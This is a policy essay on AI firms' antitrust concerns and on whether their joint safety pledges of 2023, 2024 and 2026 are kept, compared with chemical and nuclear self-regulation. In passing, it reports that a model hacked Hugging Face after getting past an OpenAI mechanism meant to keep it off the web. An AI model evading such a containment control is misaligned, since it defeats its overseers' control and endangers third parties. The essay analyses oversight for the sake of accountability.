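A company can consistently want both regulation and an exemption, since cooperation could reduce some risks while Congress debates a law. The critics have a stronger case about how much the companies are asking for. Amodei's September essay suggested a narrow waiver for safety conversations. By October, Law360 described a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would do little to protect an agreement to slow down, so a company that wants such an agreement does need a broader exemption, but it also has to explain why the public should trust it with one.

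The critics' best evidence is Altman's remark that OpenAI could start work on safety without an exemption. He was right about most of what the companies had proposed. Each company can invite outside evaluators, publish its test results, spend more on safety or delay its own model without asking a competitor, so antitrust law doesn't explain why a company would do none of these things. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's released models in 2025 without an exemption.

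But Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in OpenAI's safety work, and his remark doesn't show that the companies could agree on a speed limit without legal risk. The subscribers sued six days after four executives made friendly, mostly vague public statements. A signed agreement with dates would be much easier to challenge in court.

Even a weak antitrust case can be expensive to defend. In 2009, airline passengers sued Delta and AirTran, alleging that executives had used public investor calls to coordinate a fee for checked bags. The airlines won without a trial, but the case lasted until 2018. A lawyer advising an AI company would also consider that plaintiffs who win can collect triple damages.

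There is also some evidence that fear of antitrust liability affects ordinary safety work. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. All of them would benefit commercially from stopping Chinese companies from copying their models, so they have little apparent reason to invent a legal obstacle. But Meserole was asking Congress for help, so he had an interest in making the obstacle sound serious.

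Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that weighing safety against competition would go beyond the agencies' expertise and might encourage companies to offer other social goals as excuses.

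The companies could answer some of this suspicion by writing down a specific pacing agreement and asking the Justice Department to review it. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. If the department refused to approve the agreement, that would show that antitrust law was preventing it. If the companies never ask, it will be harder to believe that antitrust law is stopping them.

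Congress could also remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The law would bind companies that would rather keep going, whereas an antitrust exemption would leave them free to do so. Amodei asked for a law on pacing in November. A company that lobbied for the exemption but against such a law would give its critics a much better reason to call antitrust an excuse.

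## Whether joint safety commitments are kept

Antitrust law allows companies to make promises about their own conduct, such as testing each model before release. The leading AI companies have jointly made three sets of these promises, none of which carried a penalty for breaking them. They made the first at the White House in 2023, the second around a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the third at the White House in September 2026.

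### How a pledge can prevent a law

A company may promise to behave better because it expects the government to force it to anyway. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000) models when this is profitable. In the model, polluting companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a stricter law. If the public campaigns, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule.

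Campaigning is expensive for the public, because people have to learn about the problem, find each other and agree on what to ask for. In a simplified version of the model, write R for the benefit of the law that a campaign would win, C for the cost of the campaign, and V for the benefit of the companies' pledge. The public won't campaign if

R − V ≤ C

because the law would add too little to be worth the trouble. If R is 10 and C is 4, a pledge worth 6 is enough to prevent a law worth 10. If C were 12, nobody would campaign and the companies wouldn't need to promise anything. If C were only 0.5, they would have to offer 9.5, and might prefer to fight the law instead.

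We should therefore expect companies to make pledges when a law is a real threat but would take a lot of effort to pass. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies can prevent a law in more situations if they choose their pledge together, because a company deciding alone has a reason to free-ride on the others' efforts.

The public doesn't necessarily lose from this. In the example, it gets 6 without campaigning, the same as it would get from a law worth 10 after subtracting 4 for the campaign. In the full model it can do even better, so the economists thought antitrust law should let companies coordinate this kind of restraint.

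But the model assumes that companies can't go back on their pledges, for instance because they have installed cleaner equipment. An AI company can change its safety policy by editing a document. If the companies kept only half of the pledge worth 6, the public would get 3 and would have done better to campaign.

The economists tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not then regulate. Factories' releases of these chemicals fell 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, which fits the idea that companies were responding to the threat of a law. Factories also had to start disclosing their releases in 1987, so embarrassment may have led some companies to cut them.

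In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the public's side of the theory through experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, even though activists and officials presumably know more about such programmes than most voters do.

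The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so a pledge that some major companies haven't signed should do less to prevent a law. These experiments were about the environment, though, and people may react differently to AI. An announcement can also backfire by persuading people that a problem is serious enough to need a law.

A pledge may be valuable to companies even if it only postpones a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the Review of Economic Studies, concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A two-year delay matters more in AI than in most industries because companies may release several generations of models in that time.

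### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Musk's xAI, which was just starting up, never signed, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, which is called red-teaming
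2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. publish what their models can and can't do
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

The promises had no deadlines. The companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but the White House set up no way to check whether they did.

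The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that was catching up could have read it as excluding its next model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best one.

### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signers on what they had published by the end of 2024. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers independently answered each question for each company, with a source and a quotation for every answer. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

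The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. The table shows some of the best and worst results for individual promises.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average |
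| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 companies |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | No companies |

The companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them commercially. For example, every developer wants customers to know what its models can do. The high score for AI-generated audio and images is somewhat misleading, because several companies earned it without making any models that produce them. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent.

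Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The individual companies' scores fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The promise covered unreleased weights, so it still applied to Meta even though Meta gives away many of its weights.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ a lot from what they did. A company with excellent security might keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. The companies had not agreed to publish evidence, apart from their promise on public reporting. But at least one company met each of the three security criteria in public, so the others could probably have revealed something without much danger.

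The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but it is at least as likely that the leading developers already did more of this work and that the promises suited them better. Some signers barely develop models, so the promise to protect their own model weights hardly applied to them. The study therefore can't show how much the pledge changed anyone's behaviour.

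### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit. Four more joined later, including Nvidia. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, but not Apple, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

These commitments went further than the 2023 ones because the companies had to say in advance what would make them stop. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to include the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and the company's plan for staying below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

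But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. Each company also had to explain what role, if any, outsiders would play, so it could comply by saying they would have none.

By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not. xAI had published only a draft. It missed its own May deadline for a final version and released one in August.

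It was harder to tell whether companies followed their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and published the report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google, which had called the first release experimental, said it was keeping those promises. The commitments didn't specify whether an experimental model that the public can use counts as deployed, and nobody had the authority to decide.

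### Promises that companies weakened

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the decision.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now says it would consider delaying a model if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. In exchange, it promised regular public reports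 on risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic both made their restraint depend on what competitors do, which is sensible in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's version is close to the strategy that can sustain cooperation, since the company would relax its restraint only after a competitor had done something dangerous. Anthropic's version is harder to defend this way because the company gave up its firm promise before any particular breach by a rival.

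Anthropic's promise to stop was easy to keep in 2023, when its models were far from dangerous. By 2026, the company might have lost its place at the frontier by keeping it. A company is therefore likely to reconsider a promise about future models at about the time the promise starts to matter. State laws now require some companies to publish their safety plans and follow them, but the companies can still revise those plans.

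OpenAI failed to keep another promise, which it had made alone rather than jointly with other companies. In July 2023 it said it would spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The failure was easier to identify because the promise specified an amount.

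Developers also did poorly on broader scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, Google got a C, and xAI and Meta got Ds. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics published the same month, developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. The researchers had changed some of their questions and added companies, so part of that fall may reflect a harder test. Neither scorecard measures compliance with a particular pledge.

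### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for SpaceX's AI unit.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments, so they evidently don't object to voluntary promises in general.

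Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
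2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Several of the practices were not new. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that AI labs already had systems to stop their models from launching cyberattacks. But the model that hacked Hugging Face had got past an OpenAI mechanism meant to keep it off the web. This is a good argument for the second and third layers, since a company can wrongly believe a control works.

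The accord is more detailed than the Seoul commitments about who should check a company's work, but it requires less of the company when a check finds problems. At Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model they couldn't make safe enough. None of the accord's four layers includes a threshold like that. If an auditor found serious flaws, the board committee would have to see that the company fixed them, but the company could keep selling the model in the meantime.

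### The dates announced in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
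| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is following the accord | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines are mostly for setting up the system. A company could meet the auditor deadline by hiring one on 31 December, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board is even weaker, because the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

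Each company also hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote that the deal had a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is reasonable because an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The government's task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. Its vice chairs include the FTC's Andrew Ferguson. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and then had 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One vice chair is building a system for companies to report hacks and other problems.

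The task force's leaders warned AI companies that late reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not discuss any new laws or rules at that first meeting, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that ignored them. Ferguson may have more power in his other job at the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while secretly ignoring it might risk such a lawsuit, but the deception would be hard to prove because the accord's promises are so general.

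### Whether the accord is meant to prevent a law

The accord's origins fit the theory that companies make pledges to forestall laws. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that Zuckerberg started thinking about it the week before the signing, at a state dinner where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support for it. Meta had backed the moratorium on state AI laws a year before its chief executive wrote the accord, which is the main federal commitment on AI safety.

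President Trump treated the accord as a reason not to regulate. He called it "morally binding", praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and promised that the government would not restrict AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

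The timing of the deadlines also fits the model, in which companies have to offer more as a law becomes easier to pass. The White House announced the deadlines a month after voters gave Democrats control of Congress, and the first ones fall just before the new Congress meets. However, the task force's own 120-day schedule could explain the dates just as well.

The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which a company that only wanted to prevent a law would probably have left out. Anthropic's Amodei signed less than three weeks after asking governments to require outside evaluators, and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The six companies may have signed for different reasons, and preventing a law is a more convincing explanation for Meta than for Anthropic.

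### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies made a similar pledge after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join. Members agreed to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to nearby communities.

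During the 1990s, companies mostly assessed their own progress. The association did not require outside inspections or expel members for failing to follow the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used federal data on toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, and companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because poor performers can join to improve their reputation and then do little.

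Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger supports part of this. They estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But they also found that members had far fewer accidents than they would have had without joining. An accident can kill a company's own workers and shut down its plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. The pledge seems to have worked better where companies already had strong reasons to keep it.

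Companies could also cite Responsible Care when people asked them to do more. Maxwell and colleagues mention a report that Union Carbide had already used the programme to justify refusing to adopt stricter environmental practices. The association later required members to get outside certification, which suggests it came to accept that self-assessment was not enough.

### The nuclear operators' institute

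American nuclear companies went much further after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, many of them on loan from other companies, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The inspectors watch people work, compare the plant with the best in the industry, and give it a grade. The institute keeps the reports confidential, but chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting. A chief executive with a poor grade has to face peers who know that an accident at one plant could lead the government to close every plant.

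The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The companies also depended on one another financially. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes every reactor owner contribute. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges more to plants with poor grades.

Peer pressure still had limits. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to make serious changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety agency, closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh report on its management, and the company's leaders soon left. INPO had much more influence once everyone had seen the government close a reactor.

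Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't take all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO has missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had noticed.

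### How the AI pledges compare

Several conditions separate the two programmes. The table compares them with the three AI pledges.

| | Everyone important joined | Detailed standards | Outside inspection | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | No | Codes, but few targets | No | Almost none |
| Nuclear operators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dearer insurance, peer pressure, closure by the regulator |
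| White House, 2023 | No | Mostly vague | No | Bad publicity |
| Seoul, 2024 | No | Each company set its own | No | Bad publicity |
| White House, 2026 | No | Due by 31 January 2027 | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Bad publicity and the task force's displeasure |

The first two AI pledges look like Responsible Care. The 2026 accord could become more like the nuclear institute, depending mostly on what the auditors are allowed to see and what happens to their findings. Nuclear inspectors use the same standards at every plant, so a company can't get a better grade by choosing a friendlier inspector. The six AI companies have promised only minimum internal standards so far. If each company writes its own standards, the auditors' conclusions will be hard to compare.

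Incomplete membership is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. No American company could run a reactor without INPO's oversight, but Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the AI accord. A signer that spends heavily on safety could lose customers to any of them.

Like nuclear operators, AI companies depend on each other to some extent. The Hugging Face hack damaged trust in the whole industry and led to calls for stricter rules for every company in it. But an AI company has no legal duty to help pay for a competitor's accident, and no shared insurer charges it more for a poor safety record. Such insurance would be hard to copy because insurers have decades of data on reactors and almost none on AI catastrophes.

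Whether companies keep joint safety commitments depends most on the regulator. Drug companies kept their vaccine pledge under FDA oversight, and INPO was backed by an agency that could close a nuclear plant. No one in the federal government has comparable authority over AI models in general. The task force can embarrass a company or ask Congress for a law, but as of early December it had not proposed one.

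AI companies also compete for the same customers, and better rules for auditors can't change that. In the 1980s, by contrast, most American electricity companies were local monopolies, and state regulators usually let them charge customers for the cost of safety. A company that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but it didn't lose customers to a competitor. The nuclear example therefore shows that inspections and peer pressure can work among companies that aren't competing with each other, which makes it a less hopeful precedent for AI than it first appears.

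The six companies could still copy part of it without waiting for Congress. They could have their auditors grade every company against the same standards and show all the grades to all six boards. Each board and its competitors would then know if its company was the worst of the six.
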